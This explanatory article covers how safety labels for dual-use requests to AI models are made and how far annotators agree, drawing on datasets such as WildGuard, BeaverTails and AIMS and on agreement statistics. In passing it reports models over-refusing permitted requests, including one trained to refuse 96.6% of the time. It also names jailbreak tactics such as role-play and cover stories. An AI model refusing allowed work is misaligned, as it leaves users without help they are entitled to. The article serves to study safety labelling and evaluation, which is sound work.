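# Annotator disagreement over dual-use requests in AI safety data

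## What a safety label is and why dual-use requests are hard to label

A safety label is a recorded judgment that a request to an AI model, or the model's response, is harmful or acceptable. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in bulk to train models to decline harmful requests, and later to check whether the models do. An annotator, who may be a person or a model, assigns each label by applying written rules called the safety policy.

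Many requests are easy to label, but dual-use requests are hard because their answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the text alone does not show which the user has in mind. A question about a software flaw may come from the engineer who has to fix it or from someone who wants to break in. Such questions are common in biology, chemistry, computer security and medicine. Annotators often disagree about them, but most datasets keep only one label per item and so do not record the disagreement.

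### From request to label

Developers take requests from conversation logs, pay people to write them, or generate them with a model. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used all three sources in *WildGuard* to build an open tool for moderating chatbots. For their test set, they took 1,725 request-response pairs. Three annotators independently judged whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. They could also answer "unsure". The majority answer became the label, and the team dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. The team then labeled the set with GPT-4 and inspected by hand the items where its label differed from the majority's.

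The training set was far larger, at 86,759 items, and models did much of the labelling. People audited a sample of 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92% of the labels for harmful requests and 95% of those for refusals, but on only 82% of those for harmful responses.

A developer can then use the labels to train the chatbot itself to refuse requests like those marked harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the traditional method at OpenAI, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright. Developers can also use the labels to train a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or responses as they pass between the user and the chatbot. With the WildGuard classifier in front of a chatbot, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a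 model's refusals) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Testers can also use the labels to evaluate a finished model, by giving it the requests marked harmful and counting how many it refuses. The labels treated as correct in training or testing are called the ground truth.

### Four questions under one label

A "harmful" label on a request can answer any of four questions: whether the topic is dangerous, whether this user means harm, whether a full answer would help someone do harm, or whether the model should refuse. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discusses cases where the answers to these questions differ. In the table, the last column follows those rules, and the other entries are based on a plain reading of each request.

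| Request | Dangerous topic? | User means harm? | Would a full answer help someone do harm? | Should the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volume of a spherical bomb | Yes | No sign of it | Hardly: it is school geometry | No |
| The same volume, from a user who wants to build the bomb | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Common shoplifting methods, from a shop owner | Yes | No | Somewhat | No, but the answer should leave out detailed instructions |
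| How to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim | Yes | Not beyond the forgery | Yes | Yes, while suggesting proper routes |

Both bomb requests need the same formula. OpenAI refuses the second because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. It concedes that a thief could use the shoplifting answer given to the shop owner, but accepts that risk because withholding all knowledge that could be misused would make a model impractical.

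Datasets often merge the four questions. *SORRY-Bench* is a public test of whether models refuse requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorted 390 of its requests and classified 296 as clearly harmful, 29 as dual-use, 33 as "policy-only" and 32 as non-harmful. Counting every refusal of these requests as a success therefore rewards a model for refusing the harmless ones.

Researchers who use a label to answer only one question must specify the question, and they choose different ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) labels the request as expressed and does not guess at hidden intent. It counts a request as harmful if carrying it out would materially enable harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone does not make a request harmful, nor does the presence of harmful material that the user wants translated or moderated. A user's authorization counts only if the request states it. If the action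 or its likely effect remains unclear, the label is "uncertain".

*WildSEEK* (2026) instead uses a rubric that fails any answer that would bring a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal. This includes naming a drug or a catalogued software flaw precisely enough to narrow the search. An answer that a hospital pharmacist needs every day can fail this test, because the rubric doesn't consider the asker's actual purpose.

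Yuan and colleagues graded intent separately from the response. A model classified the intent as benign, dual-use or malicious from the request alone. Separate grades covered whether the response broke the policy, how helpful it was and how severe any harm would be. The researchers admit that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their classifier labeled some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

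A label based only on topic can't distinguish requests that share a topic but differ in intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 sets of such requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. The dual-use versions were the hardest to produce. The model that generated them often made them too innocent or too sinister, and a second model sent those back for rewriting. Human annotators then accepted 97.8% of the dual-use labels. That figure somewhat overstates how easy the labelling is, because the pipeline had already discarded sets that kept failing the intent check. Still, people can evidently agree that a request is ambiguous, though that doesn't mean they agree on how a model should respond to it.

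### Labels on requests and labels on responses

Labeling a request is partly a forecast, because the annotator has to imagine the answer and what someone might do with it, whereas labeling a response means judging text that already exists, so one label can't replace the other. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Annotators labeling response harm would mark both the correct answer and a refusal that lectures the user about violence as acceptable. The refusal is harmless but fails the user, so the team recorded refusals separately.

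The failure in that example is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy allows. Under-refusal means answering a request that the policy says to refuse. Yuan and colleagues point out that in biology, a model that can only comply or refuse forces its developer to trade one error for the other, because a strict line blocks students and researchers while a loose one risks giving dangerous detail to someone who will misuse it. Counting either error requires a label for how the model should have treated the request, and for dual-use requests that label is in dispute.

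A response can be safe without being a refusal. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team, describes a small model trained with a reward given only when a classifier labelled its output safe. After this training, the model refused 96.6% of the time on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests. When the team used a reward that also favoured helpfulness and penalized refusals, refusals fell to 5.3%, and the WildGuard classifier still labelled 98.1% of the responses safe. A larger Qwen model, used as a second judge, labelled 86.5% safe, so the gain in helpfulness may have made the model somewhat less safe. Even by that lower figure, most requests marked harmful received a safe response that was not a refusal.

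The same report found that public datasets follow conflicting policies, and that they conflict more over requests than over responses. The team guesses that some dataset builders allow borderline requests and trust the model to answer them safely, while others want to block the requests themselves.

Labeling responses raises its own problems. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that many safety datasets contain a request and a response but only one label. In DICES, a dataset they studied, 123 people were each asked to judge the model's responses in 350 chatbot conversations. Some marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the model had replied safely. Annotators also need a rule for responses that combine help with a warning or refusal. Under the rule in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger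 Refusal?*, a warning or a sentence of refusal does not cancel help that the response has already given.

The meaning of a response also depends on the message it answers. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels each reply in the context of the user's preceding message, because the same framing can support someone with a small worry and harm someone in acute danger.

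### One question, three askers

Suppose a user asks, with no other context, at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous. The user might be a nurse checking a prescription, a parent who has just found their child with an open packet, or a person considering suicide.

The nurse, the parent and the person at risk all typed the same words, but they need different responses. The nurse should get the full answer. The parent should get it too, along with instructions to call a poison line at once. Telling the person at risk the dose could lead to harm, so the right response is support and a route to help. Marking the request acceptable is therefore wrong for the person at risk, and marking it harmful is wrong for the other two. "Uncertain" is an accurate label, but a developer can't use it to decide what the model should do. An annotator could instead look for one response that serves all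 three tolerably, such as general safety information with an emergency number and no exact threshold. This is a reasonable compromise, although the nurse would not get the full answer.

More context sometimes makes clear how to label a request. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The Model Spec treats this as a possible sign of suicide risk, although a question about rope alone would be trivial. Often there is no such clue. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that users' intentions in conversations about suicide and self-harm are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear-cut.

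*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge misses when it doesn't know who is asking. The researchers put general health and finance questions to three leading chatbots, then had another model rate the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile of the user. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the profile described a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five personal details to each question, choosing either details users said they would disclose or details professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither set closed the gap. The size of the drop is a rough guide at best, because the researchers did not validate the judge against human ratings and the questions were about ordinary advice, not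 misuse. But scores dropped for all three chatbots and in both subjects.

### Ground truth as a decision under a policy

An annotator who has to label the painkiller question needs a rule for the missing information, and the rule comes from the policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, state outright that safety judgments have no single ground-truth answer. They define the correct label as

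y = μ<sub>s</sub>(κ, σ)

where κ is the category of harm that a request touches, σ is its severity, and μ<sub>s</sub> is the rule by which policy s turns that pair into "safe" or "unsafe". The annotator first reads off category and severity, then applies the policy. A remark that women have historically faced discrimination falls under "violence and hate", but its severity is low, so their policy labels it safe. If the policy changes, the label can change while the text stays the same: a question about wine is acceptable under most policies and unsafe under one that rules out alcohol.

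Dual-use requests make the first step harder. The severity of the painkiller question depends on who is asking, which the text does not show, so the policy has to supply a default. OpenAI's default is to assume good intentions when intent is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer. Its models should not question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. Under this kind of rule, the painkiller question would probably count as acceptable, and the developer accepts that the answer will sometimes reach a person at risk. The operator of a crisis-support app might reasonably choose the opposite default.

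*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much such choices can change a score. Its classifier has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or application. The team tested the largest version on two public sets of labelled requests, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that were flagged. When controversial requests counted as unsafe, the classifier scored 91.4 on the Aegis set and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation set. When they counted as safe, the same classifier scored 76.0 and 81.3. The boundary between safe and unsafe differs between the two sets, and anyone who tests on either one treats its labels as correct.

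A label can be wrong only relative to a stated policy. The reference label is the one that full expert review under the written policy would give, and a label error is a recorded label that differs from it. Ground truth is a looser term for whatever labels are used as correct in training or testing, including any errors. Few datasets have anything close to reference labels. DICES comes closer than most because safety experts labeled each conversation in addition to the crowd's ratings, but Oesterling and colleagues found that the policy did not specify whether changing the subject is an adequate chatbot response to a harmful remark.

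Expert review cannot determine who asked the question, because the expert reads the same text as everyone else. If the policy states a default for such cases, the painkiller question has a reference label, and an annotator who chooses a different one has made an error. Without a stated default, competent annotators may apply the policy carefully and still disagree. The question is then a contested item, and neither label is an error, because the policy has no rule that decides between them.

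## How agreement is measured and what general safety datasets report

A developer can measure how often its annotators disagree only if at least two of them label the same items. Researchers who release a safety dataset usually do this for some or all of the items and publish a single agreement score as evidence that the labels are sound. Published scores range from about 0.5 to above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that spread reflects how consistently people judge harm, but a good deal of it comes from which items the researchers chose, how many were harmful and which formula they used.

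### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be high even when the annotators are careless. If two annotators each mark a random 95% of requests as harmful without reading them, they will still agree on about 90% (0.95 × 0.95 for the requests both mark harmful, plus 0.05 × 0.05 for those both mark safe).

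Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes this luck out:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. P<sub>e</sub> is the share of items one annotator called harmful times the share the other called harmful, plus the same product for "safe". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

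For *SalamahBench*, an Arabic dataset, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) asked two native-speaking safety experts whether each of 500 requests was harmful. The experts agreed on 94.4% of the requests, calling 390 harmful and 82 safe, and split on the other 28. Each expert therefore called roughly 81% of the requests harmful, which puts chance agreement at about 0.69. Kappa is (0.944 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or 0.82.

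The number of possible labels affects kappa too. The same experts also accepted or rejected a hazard category proposed for each request, which produced a final label with twelve possible values. They agreed on this label less often, for 91.0% of requests, but kappa rose to 0.89 because two people choosing among twelve labels seldom match by chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. P<sub>o</sub> is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. P<sub>e</sub> is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the pooled labels. With three annotators and two labels, a unanimous item counts as 1 and a two-to-one split counts as 1/3, since only one of the three pairs agrees. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), three annotators judged 3,000 model responses and all agreed on 2,750. P<sub>o</sub> is therefore (2,750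 + 250/3) / 3,000, or 0.944. About 20% of the responses were unsafe, so P<sub>e</sub> is roughly 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa comes to 0.83, which matches the published figure.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave the same item, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Researchers choose how to measure distance, so on a scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", they can count a one-step difference as minor and a difference between the two ends as serious. Alpha can be calculated with missing labels, so it suits projects in which each annotator sees only some of the items. With two possible labels and no missing data, it almost equals Fleiss' kappa.

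Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, P<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the annotators call harmful. The reasoning is that people guess only on items they find hard, and that few hard items are likely in a batch where nearly every item gets the same label. As one label takes over, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0, so kappa can be low and AC1 high for the same labels.

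### The base-rate problem

Suppose two annotators label two batches of 100 requests and agree on 90 in each. In the balanced batch, they both call 45 requests harmful and 45 safe. In the lopsided batch, they both call 90 harmful and none safe. Among the ten disagreements in each batch, each annotator calls five requests harmful that the other calls safe.

In the balanced batch, each annotator calls 50 requests harmful. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided batch, each annotator calls 95 harmful. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly above the observed 0.90, and kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. Under AC1, chance agreement in the lopsided batch is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.805 / 0.905, or about 0.89.

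| Score | Balanced batch | Lopsided batch | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | How often labels match | How much of the matching is luck |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | Whether two annotators separate harmful from safe better than chance | How often they match; a few items can swing it when one label is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | The same for three or more annotators | Which annotator stands apart; it swings in the same way |
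| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 | The same with missing labels or a graded scale | How often labels match; it swings in the same way |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | How consistent labels are when one of them dominates | Whether annotators can recognise the rare label |

Both answers for the lopsided batch are calculated correctly. AC1 reflects the annotators' agreement on nine requests in ten, while kappa reflects the lack of evidence that either can recognise a safe request, since every time one called a request safe, the other called it harmful. Researchers can avoid the puzzle by reporting agreement for each label separately. In the lopsided batch, the two annotators gave 190 "harmful" labels, of which 180 matched the other annotator's label, and ten "safe" labels, none of which matched.

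Safety datasets often contain mostly harmful requests because their makers look for them. High AC1 or percent agreement on such a dataset is weak evidence that annotators agree on the acceptable requests, which are the ones that matter for over-refusal.

The base-rate problem affected a study by Abdelnasser and colleagues, in which two experts labelled 1,440 responses from Arabic language models. When asked which variety of Arabic each response was in, the experts agreed on 98.1% of responses, yet kappa was only 0.42, while AC1 was 0.98. Nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, so a handful of disagreements about the rest lowered kappa.

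A milder imbalance was enough to make kappa and AC1 give opposite rankings of which label was harder to apply. The experts agreed more often on whether a response was a refusal (90.8%) than on whether it was safe (85.8%). Kappa was nevertheless lower for refusals than for safety (0.67 against 0.71), while AC1 was higher (0.87 against 0.72).

None of these formulas can show that the labels are right, since two annotators who misread the policy in the same way get a perfect score. The scores also cannot distinguish label errors from contested items, because a disagreement counts the same whether one annotator was careless or the policy has no rule for the case.

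### Scores from general datasets

Three of the best-known agreement scores are now dated because they describe responses from the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. The two oldest come from *SimpleSafetyTests* and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large collection that labels each question-and-answer pair as a whole. *WildGuard* followed in 2024. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia built to train commercial safety classifiers.

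| Dataset | What people labelled | Annotators | Instructions | Agreement | Selection of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleSafetyTests*, 2023 | 3,000 responses to 100 requests | Three trained annotators per response | Apply the written guidelines, not personal opinion | Fleiss' kappa 0.83; 92% unanimous | Hand-written requests, harmful beyond doubt |
| *BeaverTails*, 2023 | 99,734 question-and-answer pairs | Over 70 crowdworkers, 3.34 labels per pair on average | "Safe" only if the pair carries no risk in any of 14 harm categories | 81.68% on safe or unsafe | Provocative questions, with answers from a weakly safeguarded model |
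| *WildGuard*, 2024 | 1,725 request-response pairs | Three per pair | Judge request harm, response harm and refusal separately; "unsure" allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 for request harm, 0.50 for response harm, 0.72 for refusal | Model-written requests, harmful and benign, some in disguise |
| *Aegis 2.0*, 2025 | Whole dialogues, and requests without a response | Twelve in all, at least three per item | Choose "safe", "needs caution" or a risk category | About 74% | Benign and adversarial requests from public datasets |
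| *SalamahBench*, 2026 | 500 requests in Arabic | Two native-speaking safety experts | Harmful or not, then accept or reject a proposed category | Cohen's kappa 0.82; 94.4% | Random sample of requests taken mainly from harmful-request datasets |

The 0.83 at the top of the table measures agreement about responses only. Vidgen and colleagues wrote all 100 requests as ones a model should refuse in nearly any setting, and nobody labelled them, so the score does not measure whether people agree about which requests are harmful. The researchers also revised their guidelines over several rounds to settle edge cases before the labelling began. High agreement under such guidelines shows that three people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but it does not show that a different team would have written the same rule.

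Rao and colleagues also had three people judge whether responses were harmful and computed Fleiss' kappa, but they got 0.50. Differences in the requests probably explain much of the gap. Responses to plainly harmful requests mostly either refuse or help, and annotators can tell which. The *WildGuard* requests include harmless ones that look dangerous and harmful ones inside a fictional frame, so the same kind of response can be fine for one request and harmful for another. The annotators and their instructions also differed, and the published figures are not enough to work out how much of the gap each cause explains.

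In *WildGuard*, annotators agreed most about refusals, which fits the idea that a refusal is easier to recognize than harm. The difference in agreement between request harm (0.55) and response harm (0.50) is too small to support a conclusion, because it could result from different rates of harm among the requests and responses.

The published figures for *BeaverTails* allow a rough estimate of kappa. Annotators labelled 55.36% of the items unsafe, so chance agreement was about 51%. If the reported 81.68% agreement counts pairs of annotators, kappa was about 0.63. The crowdworkers agreed less often about which answers were worse. When they ranked several answers to the same question by harmlessness, they agreed on only 60.91% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

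*CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety classifiers to new policies, interprets the 81.68% agreement rate as a sign that many *BeaverTails* items are inherently borderline. Some surely are, but careless labelling or overlapping categories would also lower the figure, and Ji and colleagues mention that some of their 14 categories overlap. The paper's own check on *BeaverTails* also points to a different cause. It applied a single common policy to a subset of the items, and most of the labels that changed did so because the two policies defined harm differently or asked a different question. For example, *BeaverTails* labels a harmful question paired with a refusal "safe", but many policies would still flag the question.

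The 74% agreement for *Aegis 2.0* is the hardest to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators choose among "safe", "needs caution" and a list of risk categories, and later reduced these labels to safe or unsafe. If the 74% refers to the two-way label and about half the items were unsafe, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.48. If it refers to the full list, where chance agreement might be 10%, it corresponds to 0.71. The "needs caution" option makes interpretation harder still, because two annotators who see the same ambiguity in a dual-use request can be recorded as disagreeing if one picks "needs caution" and the other picks a risk category.

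Abdelnasser and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 94.4% of a sample of 500 requests, so they had only one expert label each of the remaining 10,254, which nearly halved the work. A project adviser helped settle the disagreements in the sample. If the experts would have disagreed at the same rate on the rest, about 570 of those requests have a label that the other expert would have rejected, and the dataset doesn't mark which ones.

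### AIMS and the requests that classifiers find hard

Most general datasets mix easy and hard requests in unknown proportions. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected hard ones. Their dataset, AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety), draws on WildGuardMix, which contains the training and test data for *WildGuard*. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, ran them on the rest, and picked requests whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Of these requests, 70.1% were adversarial, meaning they used jailbreak tactics such as role-play or a cover story. An adversarial request in WildGuardMix can still have a harmless aim.

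Six university students, all with a bachelor's degree and some training in language processing, did the labelling as part of a course. They first labelled the same 30 requests as a pilot, and the team finished the guidelines afterwards. Each student then labelled an average of about 320 requests from one slice of the probability range, without seeing the original labels or each other's.

For each request, the student wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to obtain, without assuming any motive the text did not support. The student then chose one of four labels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The guidelines set no threshold for the two uncertain labels. The median annotation took 57 seconds.

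Students could also flag a request as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label, or because they did not want to label it. Mainly because of these flags, the team removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations, leaving 1,724 annotations on 1,275 requests. The removals probably raised the agreement score somewhat, since they excluded some of the most ambiguous requests.

Only 225 of those requests had labels from more than one student, and the other 1,050 were each labelled by one student. The 225 requests yield 945 pairs of labels, and Cohen's kappa was 0.55 after the team merged the four labels into safe and harmful. Requests that more students labelled have more weight in this figure, because a request with six labels contributes fifteen pairs and a request with two contributes one.

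The students agreed most on clear cases, with both choosing "completely harmful" in 23.9% of pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%. Ferrao and colleagues describe the disagreements as mostly between neighbouring points on the scale, not across the line between safe and harmful. That seems too reassuring, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbouring points on opposite sides of that line. If the students called about half the requests harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that they disagreed about whether a request was safe or harmful in roughly 22% of pairs.

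The students' written descriptions of user intent were closer in meaning than their wording suggests. On a measure of similarity in meaning that gives identical sentences a score of 1, the students' descriptions of the same request averaged 0.62, while a small language model's descriptions averaged 0.50 against the students'. However, students who agreed about what a user wanted could still disagree about whether it was harmful, and they had only a list of harm categories to help them decide.

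The team then compared the new labels with the original ones, many of which came from GPT-4. The two differed for 27.5% of requests. Of all requests, 15.2% changed from safe in WildGuardMix to harmful in AIMS, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. Disguise accounted for much of the change from safe to harmful, which affected 18.7% of adversarial requests but only 7.0% of the others.

The 27.5% figure does not measure the share of wrong labels in WildGuardMix. By the rough estimate above, the students disagreed with one another on about 22% of pairs, only slightly less often than they disagreed with the original labels. A single student's label is also not a reference label, although a classifier trained on the new labels performed slightly better than one trained on the old. The selection was also bound to turn up disputed labels, because the three classifiers had been trained on WildGuardMix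 and would tend to be uncertain about the kinds of request that are labeled inconsistently in it.

### Why obvious and borderline items give different scores

Agreement formulas correct for chance but not for the difficulty of the items. Difficulty can have a large effect, as two studies of WildGuardMix show. When Rao and colleagues audited 500 of its items, GPT-4's label for request harm differed from the human majority's on 8%. When Ferrao and colleagues relabelled requests on which classifiers were uncertain, the labels differed on 27.5%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first uses a majority of three people and the second relies mostly on single students, but the choice of requests is the most obvious reason for such a large gap.

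Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in responses. They compared the verdicts of the same evaluators (a safety classifier, GPT-4 and human annotators) on answers from four models. The verdicts diverged more for the two models with weak safety training than for the two with stronger training, whose answers were mostly safe.

The Arabic-speaking experts in *SalamahBench* saw mostly plain requests from harmful-request collections, while the students in AIMS saw requests that three classifiers could not classify. Their agreement scores, 0.82 and 0.55, therefore do not show that the experts judge harm better than the students do. Equal scores can also mislead. *WildGuard* and AIMS both have a kappa of 0.55 for request harm, although the AIMS requests come from the harder part of the same collection. The students may have been more consistent than the *WildGuard* annotators, perhaps because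 they wrote down the intent first, or the removal of flagged requests may have offset the added difficulty.

An agreement score for a whole dataset hides differences in agreement between types of request. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 requests, and each calls half of them harmful, both overall and within each type. They agree on 98% of 900 obvious requests and 60% of 100 dual-use requests. Overall agreement is 94.2% and kappa is 0.88, which most researchers would call excellent. On the dual-use requests alone, kappa is 0.20. If the dataset instead held 700 obvious requests and 300 dual-use ones, overall kappa would drop to 0.73, even though the annotators' agreement rate on each type would be the same.

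A high overall agreement rate is most likely to hide disagreement on subjects that make up a small part of a dataset. *SalamahBench* has 8,270 requests, of which 231 fall under indiscriminate weapons, the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two experts disagreed on 28 of 500 requests. A random sample of that size would contain about 14 indiscriminate weapons requests, so the experts could have disagreed on all of them and still reached 94.4% agreement overall.

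None of the scores in this comparison isolates dual-use requests, and AIMS, which comes closest to a set of borderline cases, consists mostly of disguised requests. Splitting up an existing sample would be of limited help because the subsets would be smaller. Even with 500 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the *SalamahBench* kappa runs from 0.75 to 0.88, and a dozen requests would support almost no conclusion. To measure agreement on dual-use requests, researchers have to deliberately collect enough of them and have several people label each one.

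## Why annotators disagree

An agreement score measures how much annotators disagree but not why, and a developer needs to know why to choose a remedy. Oesterling and colleagues name three causes: mistakes in doing the task, policy wording that allows several readings, and real differences in values. Dual-use requests add two more. The text leaves out who is asking, so annotators have to guess, and only some annotators know enough about the subject to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. The table gives invented cases in which one annotator chooses "harmful" and another "acceptable".

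| Cause | Invented case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in doing the task | A user asks how to open a former employee's mailbox, and the model suggests asking the IT department. The annotators should label only the response, but one marks it harmful because of the request. | Clearer instructions, training and quality checks |
| Ambiguous policy wording | The policy forbids "actionable" help with toxic gases. A user asks which cleaning products should never be mixed. One annotator reads the answer as a warning, the other as instructions. | Rewrite the rule so that it covers warnings |
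| Different values | A student wants a summary of published research on how a virus spreads. The policy tells annotators to weigh benefit against risk. Both understand the research, but one cares more about open science and the other about a small chance of disaster. | Hear both sides, then decide openly which weighting the policy adopts |
| Missing information | A user asks how long a sedative stays detectable in blood. One annotator imagines a patient facing a drug test at work, the other a poisoner. | Supply context, or state a default in the policy |
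| Unequal technical knowledge | A user wants help with a short program that won't run. One annotator recognises part of a tool for breaking into networks, while the other sees ordinary code. | Send the item to a specialist |

These causes overlap. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values. Whoever decides whether a warning may name the cleaning products also decides how much risk to accept for good safety advice. Setting a default for unknown users involves the same kind of choice.

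### Evidence on rules, guesswork and expertise

The clearest evidence that instructions affect agreement comes from hate speech labeling. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), 60 people in three groups of 20 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The group that gave personal opinions reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, and the group that applied detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A third group, given only a short definition of hate speech to apply, reached 0.15 and disagreed on much the same posts as the opinion group. The short definition evidently left people to use their own views. Detailed guidelines may help less with dual-use requests, because judging them can require technical knowledge that judging a hateful post does not.

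Even a long policy can be read in several ways. In the 2025 study *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, three models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.42. One response was a home-school science curriculum that omitted evolution and climate change, and the models disagreed over whether the omissions broke a rule about being factual. The study was designed to strain the policy, so the models might agree more often on ordinary requests.

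Annotators also fill in missing information differently. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examined safety labels for AI-generated images and found that most annotators expected an image to harm other people more than themselves, but they had different ideas of who those people were. Anyone labelling a dual-use request has to guess who the user is as well as who might be harmed.

The effect of annotators' technical knowledge on disagreement is hard to isolate. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that human evaluators may lack knowledge of the field they are judging, but notes that biosecurity experts also differ widely on how much risk AI poses. Specialists may therefore disagree about a response even when they understand it equally well.

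Annotators in *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) agreed less on the overall harm of a response than on two more specific ratings. Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise judged model responses to 173 high-risk scientific questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. They first rated how workable the instructions in a response were and how much it added to what the public can easily find. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for workability and 0.77 for added information. They then rated overall harm from 1 to 5, and alpha fell to 0.57.

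The researchers conclude that the experts disagreed because they weighed the two parts differently, not because they lacked knowledge. For example, they had to compare detailed instructions for something of little consequence with a vague account of an extreme weapon. The experts largely agreed when they rated the parts and then disagreed when they rated the whole, which supports this explanation. However, narrow questions are easier to answer consistently, which may explain some of the difference in agreement.

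### Inferring an annotator's rules from the labels

A developer could simply ask annotators for their reasons, but this takes time, and people often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead work backwards from the labels. They build an Annotator Policy Model for each annotator, which is a small, readable model that predicts that annotator's labels. The method has three steps:

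1. **Mark the concepts in each text.** For *BeaverTails*, GPT-4o listed words and phrases relevant to safety, and the team merged them into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition" for bullets and gunpowder. A text-similarity model then marked the concepts present in each text, about ten on average. A mark records only that drugs come up, for example, and not that the mention is harmful.
2. **Fit a simple rule to each annotator's labels.** One version gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of those present. The other is a list of conditions, any one of which makes the text unsafe. The list for GPT-4o included "weaponry" by itself, and "drug types" together with "exchange of goods or services".
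3. **Compare the rules.** Every rule uses the same concepts, so the researchers can list the concepts or conditions that appear in one annotator's rule but not in another's.

The weighted version has the form

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>483</sub>c<sub>483</sub>), with every w<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0

where c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if concept j is present and 0 if not, w<sub>j</sub> is its weight, b is a starting value that normally favours "safe", and σ turns the sum into a probability.

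Since no weight can be negative, a concept can only count against a text. The list of conditions has the same limit. Oesterling and colleagues chose this deliberately, to avoid absurd rules such as "text is safe if it mentions food". But some annotators judge dual-use requests more leniently when the user mentions a hospital or an authorised security test, and neither version can represent that directly.

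The team tested the method on labels from five model annotators (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and three Qwen models). They report accuracy above 80%, but this holds for only three of the five annotators on the *BeaverTails* drugs and weapons category, where accuracy was 80% to 83%. For the other two, it was 71% to 76%. On WildGuardMix, accuracy was 74% to 80% across all five, and the lists of conditions caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe. The lists therefore only roughly describe how an annotator labels.

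The researchers ran two further tests of whether the rules capture what determines the labels. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and comparing the rules fitted to each run's labels revealed the difference in instructions. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a rule relied on. In most cases the annotator's label for the edited text matched the rule's prediction, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

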